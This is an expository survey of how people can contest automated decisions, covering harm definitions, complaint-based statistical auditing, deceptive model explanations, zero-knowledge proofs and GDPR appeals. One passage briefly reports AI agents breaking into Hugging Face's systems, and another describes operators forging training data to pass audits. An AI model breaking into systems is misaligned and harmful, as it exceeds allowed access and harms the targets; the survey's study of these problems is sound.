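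In an earlier version of the advisor, the person affected does raise an objection. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The law's norms require the house to alert the police, while the parents' norms require it to alert only the parents. The teenager replies with an undercutter, arguing that smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal behaviour. But the house has observed that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the argument. Two preferred extensions remain, one for alerting the police and one against. If legality ranks highest among the values, one method of comparing the extensions favours alerting the police, while another leaves them tied.

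A visitor whose voice the smart speaker records does not belong to the household, as the teenager does, and has no set of norms in the main example. Yet Liao and colleagues believe that people who merely share an environment with a system should have some influence over it. They also consider letting users turn the advisor off. This may be reasonable if the advisor protects only the user, but turning it off would also remove any protection it gave the visitor.

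The design also requires stakeholders to predict which situations will be morally sensitive, although they can amend their norms later. Someone has to write the fallback rules, which Liao and colleagues take as given. They include a safeguard that stops a stakeholder from triggering a rule in its own favour merely by classifying the situation as the rule requires. If the fallback rules leave a dilemma unresolved, the advisor might let the agent choose. The evidence for the method consists of proofs and worked examples, with no trials on real stakeholders.

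The advisor could provide the rule that was missing from the dispute about the delivery robot. The operator's norm might be to take the shortest route, and the residents' to keep robots away from their doors at night. A fallback rule might rank residents above the operator between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. These norms ignore the length of the detour, so the residents would win even if it took three hours. The operator could combine the two methods by using the planner to calculate the detour and applying the fallback rule only if the detour adds less than, say, five minutes. Residents could then contest that limit.

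### Whether the action did harm

Once the robot has passed the resident's door and woken her, a new plan can only help on later nights. She might still claim that the robot harmed her and want an apology or compensation. Testing that claim formally requires a definition of harm.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, analyse harm through causation. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers define what it means for doing x rather than x′ to cause outcome o rather than o′:

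- The agent did x, and o happened.
- For some set of other facts, if the agent had done x′ while those facts stayed as they actually were, o′ would have happened instead.
- No part of x alone meets these conditions, so x contains nothing superfluous.

For x to be harmful, o must also be worse for the person than o′ and leave her below a "default utility", a cut-off level of well-being.

Richens, Beard and Thompson propose a different test in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default action, or zero if she would have been no better off. They criticise the account of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern as too permissive, because they think an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful.

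Suppose the operator had a standby robot that would have taken the same route and woken the resident if the first robot had stayed in the depot. The first robot went out and woke her, so the standby robot never left.

| Comparison | Would she have slept? | Did the first robot harm her? |
|---|---|---|
| Default action: the first robot stays in, so the standby robot goes | No | No |
| Default action: the operator sends no robot until morning | Yes | Yes |
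| Causal test: the first robot stays in, and the standby robot stays in too, as it actually did | Yes | Yes, if her night was below the default utility |

The causal test finds harm because it can hold fixed the fact that the standby robot stayed in the depot. The counterfactual test takes into account what the standby robot would have done, so its verdict depends on the default action. The default in the second row seems fairer, since the resident objects to the operator's decision to send a robot, whichever one it is. The operator would argue for the default in the first row, but it owns both robots, and it would be strange if keeping a spare made it blameless for the noise.

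Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also have a stricter notion of harm, which doesn't hold other facts fixed in this way. According to *Counterfactual harm*, it is essentially the counterfactual test, except that it uses whichever default action makes the harm greatest and then applies the cut-off. If sending no robot until morning was a possible action, the operator also harmed her under the strict version. Without the cut-off, an operator would count as harming everyone it could have benefited but didn't.

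The causal account therefore still depends on the choice of a default. If the default is the utility of an undisturbed night, the robot harmed the resident by waking her. If it is the utility of a night with one interruption, because the estate is already noisy, the robot did her no harm. An operator that had made the estate noisy could then cite that noise in its defence. A fairer procedure would fix the default before anyone knew whom it would favour, or let the resident state the comparison herself, as she did when she asked why the robot passed at night rather than by day. The operator could still argue that her alternative was unreasonable.

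Even if both tests show harm, the operator may have been right to send the robot, since the parcel might have contained medicine that somebody needed before morning. The definitions determine whether she was worse off in the relevant sense, but someone still has to decide whether the operator had a good enough reason and what it owes her.

### Agents that act through language models

A language model can now act as an agent by sending messages, changing calendars and using other software for its user. Mirsky and colleagues describe an assistant that organises someone's week, which involves negotiating with other people. They list bystanders among the roles people can have around an agent, and note that a person's role affects what she can observe and whether she is a party to the interaction. However, their proposals on contestability are mainly about users, who should be able to identify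 an agent's assumptions, challenge its premises and see how the challenge changes its conclusion.

Suppose the assistant moves a meeting with a colleague from 2 p.m. to 7 a.m. The colleague might ask, "Why 7 a.m. rather than 2 p.m.?" To answer, the assistant could look for another schedule that keeps the meeting at 2 p.m. If that schedule requires the user to miss a hospital appointment, an honest explanation would reveal something private. The assistant could say only that the user is unavailable, but then the colleague couldn't judge whether the reason was good enough. The resident's question about the robot raised no such problem, because the operator only had to disclose a route.

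The colleague might also claim to have childcare duties at 7 a.m. when she just wants to sleep. Mirsky and colleagues warn that other people may misrepresent their constraints to get a better arrangement, so an assistant that accepted every outside objection would be easy to exploit. But if it ignored them all, its user could shift any inconvenience on to others. The assistant needs a way to check claims or a limit on how much it concedes without evidence, and the colleague needs someone other than the assistant to appeal to.

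The earlier methods don't carry over automatically to language models. A conventional planner has a fixed list of actions with stated conditions and effects, whereas a language model may write its plan in ordinary sentences. A person or program must then translate the plan and the objection into a formal problem. Any formal guarantee depends on that translation, and Mirsky and colleagues add that the guarantee can also fail if a tool has unexpected effects. The restricted schedule might then satisfy the colleague's constraint in the formal problem while the assistant's next message still asks her to come at 7 a.m.

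Sometimes an agent gives outsiders no chance to object. Mirsky and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which disclosed the incident in July 2026. The target of a break-in is not asked for its norms beforehand, so limits on such actions have to be in place before the agent starts work.

For ordinary tasks, the time available for an objection could depend on whether the agent can undo the action. Mirsky and colleagues want rules for when an agent should act, ask or hand back control, and they say these rules must account for reversibility, among other factors. The assistant might move a meeting at once, since it can reverse the change if the colleague objects. Before cancelling the booking for the only room that fits the meeting, it should tell the attendees and wait for their replies.

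## Combining many complaints into evidence about a system

The applicant's contract proves that her file is out of date. It doesn't show whether the bank made one clerical error or refreshes its employment data so rarely that it wrongly refuses many people with new contracts. A single objector can sometimes expose a general fault, as the woman in Ioannou and Michael's script did when she made the bank admit that it had relied on her gender. But an objector usually sees only her own case and can't tell how often the same thing happens to others.

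A pool of complaints can reveal a pattern even if outsiders have no access to the model, but only if someone analyses the complaints together. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) compare two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint in its database to the financial company concerned, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from this database, although academics who analysed the complaints collectively found worrying trends. Health agencies, by contrast, monitor the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and have discovered several this way.

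### What the test compares

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a database of complaints about one system and a statistical test for finding groups that the system harms disproportionately. A report only has to contain the features that place a person in a group, such as age or sex. Groups can overlap and don't have to be demographic. For a medicine, a group might be the people who received a particular batch. The loan applicant's group could be everyone whose employment contract changed in the past year.

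Let μ⁰ be the group's share of all applicants, which the administrator of the database must know, and μ its share of complaints. The administrator chooses a factor β and tests two hypotheses for each group:

- Null hypothesis: μ is no more than βμ⁰.
- Alternative: μ is greater than βμ⁰.

The test checks whether the group accounts for more complaints than its size would predict if β is 1, or more than one and a half times as many if β is 1.5.

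This comparison can only detect unequal harm. If the bank wrongly refused people in every group equally often, and those people were equally likely to complain, each group's share of complaints would match its share of applicants. The test would then probably never raise an alarm, however many complaints arrived. People who monitor vaccines and drugs more often compare reports of a side effect with its historical rate, which can reveal a problem that affects everyone.

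### Updating the evidence after every complaint

Suppose people with recently changed contracts make up 20 per cent of applicants. The administrator sets β to 1 and compares a 20 per cent share of complaints with a 40 per cent share. The evidence starts at 1. A complaint from the group is twice as likely under the larger share (0.4/0.2), so it multiplies the evidence by 2. Any other complaint multiplies it by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After 30 complaints, 12 of them from the group, the evidence is:

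2¹² × 0.75¹⁸ ≈ 23

The administrator raises an alarm if the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate it will accept. For a rate of 5 per cent the threshold is 20, so these complaints are enough.

The rate holds however often the administrator looks, for a reason that can be shown with a gambler who starts with £1 and whose money changes by the same multipliers. If the group's true share of complaints is 20 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the bets are fair and her expected wealth stays at £1. Suppose she stops as soon as she has at least £20. If she got there more than one time in 20, her average wealth would be more than £1, which fair bets can't produce. The probability that the evidence ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent. If the true share is below 20 per cent, the bets are worse than fair and the probability is lower still. This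 result is Ville's inequality, and statisticians call a process like the gambler's wealth a test martingale.

An ordinary significance test fixes the number of observations in advance. A test planned for 30 complaints would need only 11 from the group to reach significance. But if the administrator repeated it after every complaint and stopped at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate would rise far above 5 per cent. The sequential test requires slightly more evidence, but the administrator can check it at any time. If the evidence fell back below 20 after later complaints, the alarm would still be valid, because the limit on false alarms applies to the highest value the evidence ever reaches.

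The alarm rejects a share of 20 per cent or less, but it doesn't establish a share of 40 per cent. To show that the share is above 30 per cent, the administrator would set β to 1.5 and use multipliers of 0.4/0.3 and 0.6/0.7. The same 30 complaints would then give evidence of only about 2. If the true share were 40 per cent, the test would need roughly 30 complaints on average with β at 1, but roughly 140 with β at 1.5. The test also needs more complaints when the group is small. A group with 2 per cent of applicants and 4 per cent of complaints is over-represented by the same factor of two, but detecting this would take roughly 400 complaints.

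The method of Dai, Gradu and colleagues doesn't require the administrator to guess a figure like 40 per cent. A complaint from the group multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(1 − βμ⁰), and any other complaint multiplies it by 1 − λβμ⁰. In the example, λ is 1.25, but they keep it between 0 and 1, and an algorithm adjusts it after each complaint, using only the complaints received so far. They also describe a simpler test that counts the group's complaints and raises an alarm if the count exceeds the expected number by a large enough margin.

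### Testing many groups at once

If the administrator tests 100 groups, each at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it could get about five false alarms even if no group is over-represented. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the threshold by the number of groups. With ten groups the threshold is 200, so evidence of 23 is no longer enough. The correction requires fairly few extra complaints because the evidence grows by multiplication. In the example, with a true share of 40 per cent, the test would need about 22 more complaints for ten groups and about 45 more for 115 groups.

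The administrator also has to list the groups before looking at the complaints. If it notices that many of the first 30 came from people with new contracts and then tests that group on the same 30, it has in effect tested every group it might have noticed. It could avoid this by starting the test with the next complaint.

An administrator that only wants to know whether something is wrong somewhere can instead average or multiply the evidence from several streams of data, two methods studied in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026). Averaging keeps the threshold at 20 and is never slower than the Bonferroni correction, since the average is at least the highest value divided by the number of streams. But it doesn't identify the group with the problem. Multiplying can be much faster when many streams show a fault, but it is unsafe for overlapping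 groups in one database. A complaint from a woman under 25 would count once for women and again for people under 25, as if it were two independent pieces of evidence.

### From complaints to harm

Even a correct alarm shows only that a group is over-represented among complaints. Concluding that the bank wrongly refuses people in that group more often requires an assumption about who complains. Dai, Gradu and colleagues define a report-to-incidence ratio, which here is the number of complaints divided by the number of wrong refusals. If a group's ratio is at most b times the ratio for all applicants, an alarm at β means the group's rate of wrong refusals is at least β/b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the rate is at least 1.4 times the average.

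They also show how to estimate the rate of harm itself. Suppose 1 per cent of all applicants complain, and that in one group the rate is 2 per cent among members whom the bank wrongly refused and 1 per cent among the other members. An alarm at a β of 1.5 means that at least 1.5 per cent of the group complains, so the bank must have wrongly refused at least half of its members. But if the rate among the other members is 1.5 per cent, the same alarm could occur even if the bank wrongly refused no one in the group.

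In the worked example, the group's share of complaints would reach 40 per cent without any difference in treatment if its members were about 2.7 times as likely as other applicants to complain. The test could also miss a real difference in treatment. If the bank wrongly refused the group's members twice as often as other applicants, but they were half as likely to complain about it, their share of complaints would stay at 20 per cent.

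Studies of complaints to city authorities suggest that such differences are common. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, analysed reports of problems such as damaged street trees in New York and Chicago, and found that some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster where more residents were white, had degrees or had high incomes. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, estimate that the reporting rate in New York is 24 per cent higher for white than for Black residents. If loan applicants behave similarly, the test may be more likely to miss a disadvantaged group than to wrongly implicate a bank.

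Liu and colleagues measure these differences using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the problem exists, and the number of later reports shows how readily people nearby report it. If three more reports arrive over 30 days, the estimated rate is one every ten days. This correction doesn't work for loans, because usually only one person experiences each refusal. An administrator could instead check the files of a random sample of refused applicants, including people who never complained. Without that information, the administrator can raise β until the conclusion would hold even under the largest plausible difference in reporting. The test can be rerun at a higher β on the same complaints without losing the statistical guarantee.

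### Two studies on real data

Dai, Gradu and colleagues applied the method to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They processed the reports in the order they arrived, tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, and accepted a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The table shows how many reports the betting-style test needed and the date in 2021 when it would have raised each alarm.

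| β | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

Later medical studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk, so the test identified the right group, possibly sooner than researchers did at the time. However, the researchers who ran the test chose myocarditis with hindsight. An administrator in early 2021 would have needed some other reason to look at it, such as the case studies doctors were publishing. VAERS also receives mandatory reports from manufacturers and health professionals, whereas a loan database would depend on people choosing to complain.

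The mortgage study used real lending decisions from 2019 but simulated the complaints. It covered about 183,000 applicants whom three large American lenders had refused, and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. A refusal counted as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The researchers simulated three patterns of complaint: people with healthier finances complained more, everyone complained, or people with weaker finances complained more. They ran each test on 100 random orderings. The table gives the average number of complaints before the betting-style test raised its first alarm. The figure in brackets is the rate of harm in the first group flagged, as a multiple of the average rate.

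| β | Healthier finances complain more | Everyone complains | Weaker finances complain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

At a β of 1.8, one of the 100 runs behind the first figure raised no alarm within 40,000 complaints. Even when the people with the weakest case complained most, the test found groups that had suffered clearly more harm than average. A faster, approximate version of the counting test did worse: with the same pattern of complaints and a β of 1.6, it stopped after an average of 271 complaints, but the groups it flagged had suffered only 1.05 times the average rate of harm.

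These results are encouraging, but the simulated applicants complained far more readily than real ones probably would. In the third pattern, 90 per cent of the people in the worst financial position complained. The decision to complain also depended only on a person's finances, so the study didn't test what happens if a group distrusts the database or has never heard of it. A healthy debt ratio also doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, since the lender may have had another reason, such as a poor credit history.

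### False complaints and wrong group sizes

The false-alarm rate holds only if each new complaint, given those before it, is no more likely to come from the group than the null hypothesis allows. A coordinated campaign breaks this condition. If the first five complaints all came from the group, the evidence would reach 32 and raise an alarm. A campaign that began after 30 ordinary complaints, six of them from the group, would need nine false ones in a row. The bank's supporters could also hide a real problem by filing complaints in the name of other groups, since each would cut the evidence by a quarter. Honest complaints could also cause a false alarm, for example if a news story about new contracts prompted many members of the group to complain at once.

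No choice of threshold fixes this. The administrator could require an application number, accept one complaint per application and check a sample of complaints against documents. But stricter checks make complaining harder, and Dai, Raji and colleagues warn that people may not use a reporting system that is too burdensome.

Underestimating the group's size can also cause a false alarm. If the bank counts people with new contracts from its own outdated files, it will miss many of them. Suppose the group makes up 30 per cent of applicants, not 20 per cent, and its members complain no more than anyone else. The average multiplier is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 1.125, which favours an alarm, and the evidence will eventually pass 20 even though the bank treats everyone alike. The administrator could guard against this by using the highest plausible estimate of the group's size, though this would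 make the test slower. If the size changes over time, the test can use a new figure for each complaint.

### What an alarm justifies

An alarm is a good reason to investigate. In the loan case, an investigator could take a sample of refused applicants with new contracts and compare the bank's files with their documents. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that a charity running such a database could use an alarm to start gathering evidence for a discrimination case.

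An alarm isn't a reason to reverse any particular refusal. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 5 per cent of all applicants but 10 per cent of those with new contracts. It still decides most applications from the group correctly, and some of the people who complained would have defaulted. Whether or not the test raises an alarm, the loan applicant must still use her contract to show that her own refusal was wrong. If there is no alarm, the bank can't use that against her, since the group may be small or reluctant to complain.

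What happens after an alarm depends partly on who runs the database. If the bank runs it, the bank can investigate quickly and correct its data or model, but it can also ignore the alarm or keep it secret. An outside organisation can publish its findings but can't make the bank act on them. In 2021, Mozilla used reports from volunteers to show that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded in public but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, which collects data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, had more success. Its statistics helped drivers to organise and led to legislation.

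## Checking what the operator discloses

If YouTube had announced a change to its algorithm, Mozilla's volunteers would have had to take its word for it or collect their reports again. The loan applicant is in a similar position. The bank wrote that it refused her because her income was unstable, but she can't see the model, so she doesn't know whether that was the real reason.

### A false reason that fits

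Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this situation to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He can't admit this, because it is illegal, so he gives each person a reason they are likely to accept, such as their shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan ask whether someone who sends her data to a remote service and gets back a decision with a reason could detect such a lie.

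They divide the features into legitimate ones and ones the operator wants to hide. A model is legitimate if changing the hidden features never changes its decision. The user can check that the reason fits her own data and is compatible with the decision. She can't check whether the same reason leads to the same decision for other people. This allows a dishonest operator to deceive her in three steps:

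1. It decides with its real, discriminatory model.
2. It builds a second model that ignores the hidden features but gives the same decision for this user.
3. It explains the second model.

Suppose the bank approves everyone born in the country but refuses people born abroad who have unstable incomes. The applicant was born abroad and her income is unstable. The bank takes its decision tree, removes the question about birthplace and keeps the branch she followed. The remaining rule, "refuse people with unstable incomes", matches both her file and her refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan give an algorithm that prunes decision trees in this way. For other kinds of model, a suitable substitute always exists, because half of all possible legitimate models would give her the same decision.

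They conclude that nobody can detect the deception from a single answer. An honest bank that refused everyone with an unstable income would have sent her the same letter.

### Comparing answers

Suppose the bank approved Grant, who was born in the country and matches the applicant on every legitimate feature, including the unstable income. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair. They prove that a model has at least one incoherent pair if and only if it uses a hidden feature, so one pair is enough to show that the bank's model uses one.

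Real applicants rarely match so closely. If Grant had more savings, the bank could give that as its reason for approving him. The proof also assumes that a reason is a general rule that produces the same decision whenever it applies. If the bank wrote only that an unstable income "counted against" the applicant, it could approve Grant without contradicting itself.

People could instead submit invented profiles that differ only in the hidden features. Le Merrer and Trédan simulated this with 30 small neural networks trained on the German Credit dataset. They treated four features as hidden (employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner) and swapped them between 50 people. Swapping all four changed 4.25 per cent of the decisions, and swapping only sex and personal status changed 0.27 per cent.

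They report that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99 per cent confident of finding an incoherent pair. Those figures correspond to 99.9 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent, the number of pairs in the first case is:

ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 0.0425) ≈ 107

The second case needs about 1,700 pairs. A consumer group might manage 107, but an operator can limit the number of queries or block people who send too many. The low rates may also mean that these networks made little use of the hidden features, since the researchers didn't build the networks to discriminate. A bank that relied heavily on birthplace would be easier to catch.

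### True reasons that the operator selects

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines explanations that an algorithm produces after a decision. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging her own model, from adversarial ones, where the two sides have opposing interests. The developer wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that expects a complaint has reason to prefer one the applicant can't use against it, and may not need to lie to provide it.

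They argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason with which to compare the bank's explanation. Many explanations fit the same decision, and the bank has four choices that can influence which one the applicant gets.

| The bank's choice | What Bordt and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Explanation method | Four methods disagreed about which features mattered most for the same person and model |
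| Settings and selection | On German Credit, one person could have more than 100 different counterfactuals |
| Model | Two models that agreed on 94 per cent of predictions had different explanations, even for a person on whom they agreed |
| Reference data | A different comparison group shifted almost all the influence from one feature to another |

SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that compares a person with a reference group, illustrates the last choice. If a model adds up weighted features, SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the person's value and the group's average. Suppose an applicant's file shows an unstable income, which lowers the credit score by 30 points, and a lack of savings, which lowers it by 20.

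| Reference group | Effect of unstable income | Effect of no savings |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants: 20% have unstable incomes, 50% have no savings | −30 × 0.8 = −24 | −20 × 0.5 = −10 |
| Temporary workers: 90% have unstable incomes, 50% have no savings | −30 × 0.1 = −3 | −20 × 0.5 = −10 |

With the first group, the applicant would learn that her income mattered most and could send in her contract. With the second, the bank could truthfully report that her lack of savings mattered most, and she might never discover the outdated entry.

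A regulator could prescribe the method, its settings and the reference group, so that the bank couldn't choose them after seeing who has complained. Bordt and colleagues see no principled way to choose among the many plausible options, but the rule would serve this purpose even if the prescribed method weren't uniquely correct. The bank would still have some influence through its choice of model, because equally accurate models can have different explanations.

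Bordt and colleagues also argue that explanations are redundant for an outside examiner. To check whether an explanation matches the model, the examiner must be able to query the model, and with that access she would do better to test its decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator, but it helps the applicant less, since she may get only a letter and a few what-if queries. The bank answers those queries, and the applicant can't tell whether the answers come from the model that refused her.

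### Sealing the rule in advance

Publishing the bank's model might expose trade secrets or help people game the system, and people would still wonder whether the bank had used that model in their own cases. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes using cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to check that the bank used the model it had committed to, while keeping the model secret.

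A commitment lets the bank fix its lending rule without yet revealing it. To make one, the bank can combine the rule with a secret random number, apply a standard mathematical function and publish the short result. Nobody can work out the rule from the result, and the bank can't find a different rule that produces the same result. To open the commitment, the bank reveals the rule and the random number so that others can repeat the calculation.

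The random number protects secrets that are easy to guess. Without it, someone could find out whether a file listed a "temporary" or "permanent" contract by trying both words and seeing which one matched.

Commitments alone don't stop the bank from sealing a meaningless document or refusing to open the envelope. A court could penalise it for this and assume the worst about the contents. But Kroll and colleagues would rather prevent the problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the loan case, the procedure would be as follows:

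1. Before it receives her application, the bank commits to its lending rule, f, and publishes the commitment, A, with a date.
2. When she applies, it commits to her file, x. This commitment is B.
3. It applies the rule and commits to the result, y. This commitment is C.
4. It produces a proof that the contents of A, B and C satisfy f(x) = y.
5. She or anyone else checks the proof using A, B and C, without seeing the rule.
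6. If she contests the refusal, a court can order the bank to open the commitments.

In many proof systems, software represents the calculation as polynomials. If the bank falsifies a step, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. The verifier compares them at a point chosen at random from a much larger set, so a false calculation will almost certainly fail. The bank masks the polynomials with random values so that the test doesn't reveal the rule.

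The date on A shows that the bank didn't write its rule to exclude this particular applicant. If the bank uses the same A for everybody, people can also check that it applied one rule to all of them. This check would help when a regulator has approved a particular version. Kroll and colleagues mention American voting systems in which officials replaced certified software with uncertified updates. A proof tied to the certified version would have exposed the change.

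A proof can also show what a rule would output for different inputs. For example, it can show that changing a person's gender would leave her credit score unchanged. The bank could use the same technique to prove what its rule outputs for a file that lists a permanent contract. The applicant would then know that the answer to her what-if query came from the same rule the bank used to refuse her.

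### Proofs for machine-learning models

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to the problem that Bordt and colleagues describe. The bank commits to one set of model weights. Each customer then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. The bank could no longer build a different model to explain each refusal, as in Le Merrer and Trédan's attack.

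A bank that controlled LIME's random sampling could try many samples and keep the explanation it liked best. Yadav and colleagues prevent this by making the sample depend on two random numbers. The bank commits to its number before the applicant sends hers. The proof also covers the model's output at every sampled point.

Fitting LIME's linear model to these outputs inside the proof would be slow, so the bank fits it separately and proves that its solution is close to the best one. It does this with a second calculation, which gives a lower limit on the error of any solution. If the bank's solution has an error of 5.02 and the limit is 5.00, no other solution can improve on it by more than 0.02.

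They tested the system on three datasets, including German Credit, using neural networks with two layers of 16 units and at most about 700 weights. With 300 sampled points, producing the bank's proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. The proof was about 13 kilobytes and took at most 0.12 seconds to check.

Another version is designed for people far from the approval threshold, for whom ordinary LIME may find the same decision at every nearby point. It first searches for a close point with the opposite decision, then explains the model around that point. This raised the average proving time from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes and the checking time from 0.11 to 0.30 seconds.

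Other systems prove different properties of much larger models. *FairZK* (2025) reports proving a measure of fairness for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, which proves what a language model computed. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for a model with seven billion parameters, and the proof took 2.36 seconds to check.

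At least some kinds of proof are getting faster to produce. *Sable* (2026) reports figures for a model with 32 billion parameters that work out at roughly 0.02 seconds per token (a word or part of one). But Sable doesn't yet provide zero knowledge, so it wouldn't suit a bank that wanted to keep its model secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that proving a computation takes about 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model.

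*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs as a product, and judged them far too expensive for the most advanced models. Cost is a weaker excuse for a lender, whose model may be much smaller. The lender could also make the commitments when it makes a decision and produce the proof only if someone asks.

### What a proof leaves open

The applicant's refusal would pass this kind of check. Her file lists a temporary contract, and the bank can prove that the committed rule turns that entry into a refusal. In the notation of Freiesleben and colleagues, the proof confirms that the bank computed its actual decision, d̂(x̃), correctly, but not that this decision matches d(x), the one her true features warrant.

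| What she suspects | What the proof can establish |
|---|---|
| The bank used a special rule for her | It used the committed rule, and others can check that their commitments match hers |
| The bank changed the rule after seeing her application | It fixed the rule by the date of the commitment |
| The bank has the wrong contract on file | Nothing about her contract, only the result for the recorded entry |
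| The rule ignores her payment history | Which inputs the rule uses, if the bank proves this too, but not which it should use |
| The rule is unfair | Whether it meets one stated definition of fairness, if the bank proves this too |
| An unstable income is a bad reason to refuse her | Nothing |

Kroll and colleagues accept that following a rule consistently doesn't make the rule good. A digital signature from her employer could help with the third suspicion, because the bank could then prove that the entry came from a genuine document. But her old temporary contract was genuine too, so the bank would also have to prove that it had used her latest contract.

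A proof that LIME ran correctly also does not prevent the bank from training a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. The explanations in their experiments listed only the five most influential features, so birthplace could affect a decision without appearing if it ranked sixth.

Yadav and colleagues suggest requiring a proof of training to deal with manipulated models. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. However, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an operator can follow the declared training procedure on data it has forged. In one attack, a model was certified as more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit data but got less than 30 per cent of new cases right. The attack worked because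 the operator knew the audit data beforehand, so an auditor should use fresh data that is independent of the model and its training data.

A reviewer at the bank might also mistake a valid proof for an answer to the applicant's complaint. But the applicant could use the same commitments to support her case. If the bank gives her the key to B, she can show exactly what her file contained when the bank refused her. The bank could not then quietly correct the entry and claim it had known about her permanent contract all along.

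## Legal rights of appeal and how people use them

Cryptography could help the applicant prove what her file contained when the bank refused her, but she also needs someone obliged to hear her appeal. In the European Union, her right to appeal comes mainly from Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The right to contest under the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), an operator that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If another law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article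 22 doesn't require them to include a right to contest.

The bank does the first review itself. Lyons and colleagues report that guidance on the GDPR suggests an internal review but doesn't specify how the operator should carry it out. They cite Kaminski's doubt that a company will provide an adequate process when its interests differ from those of its users. If the bank rejects the applicant's appeal, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

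Article 22 applies only to decisions that software makes alone. If a bank officer genuinely considers each application and treats the model's output as one factor, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to contest a refusal, even if the same outdated entry led to it.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to lenders. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating such a score automatically is itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. A credit agency and a lender therefore can't avoid the article by having the agency calculate the score and the lender send the refusal.

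In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a customer was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the system's operator claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

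### Uber's suspended drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and Article 13, which covers the information people must receive (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or whom it flagged for suspected fraud. Some drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

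The authority also found that Uber hadn't properly informed the drivers or given them adequate opportunities to challenge its decisions, as Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*. These failures are connected because a driver who doesn't know that software suspended him has no reason to think that Article 22 applies.

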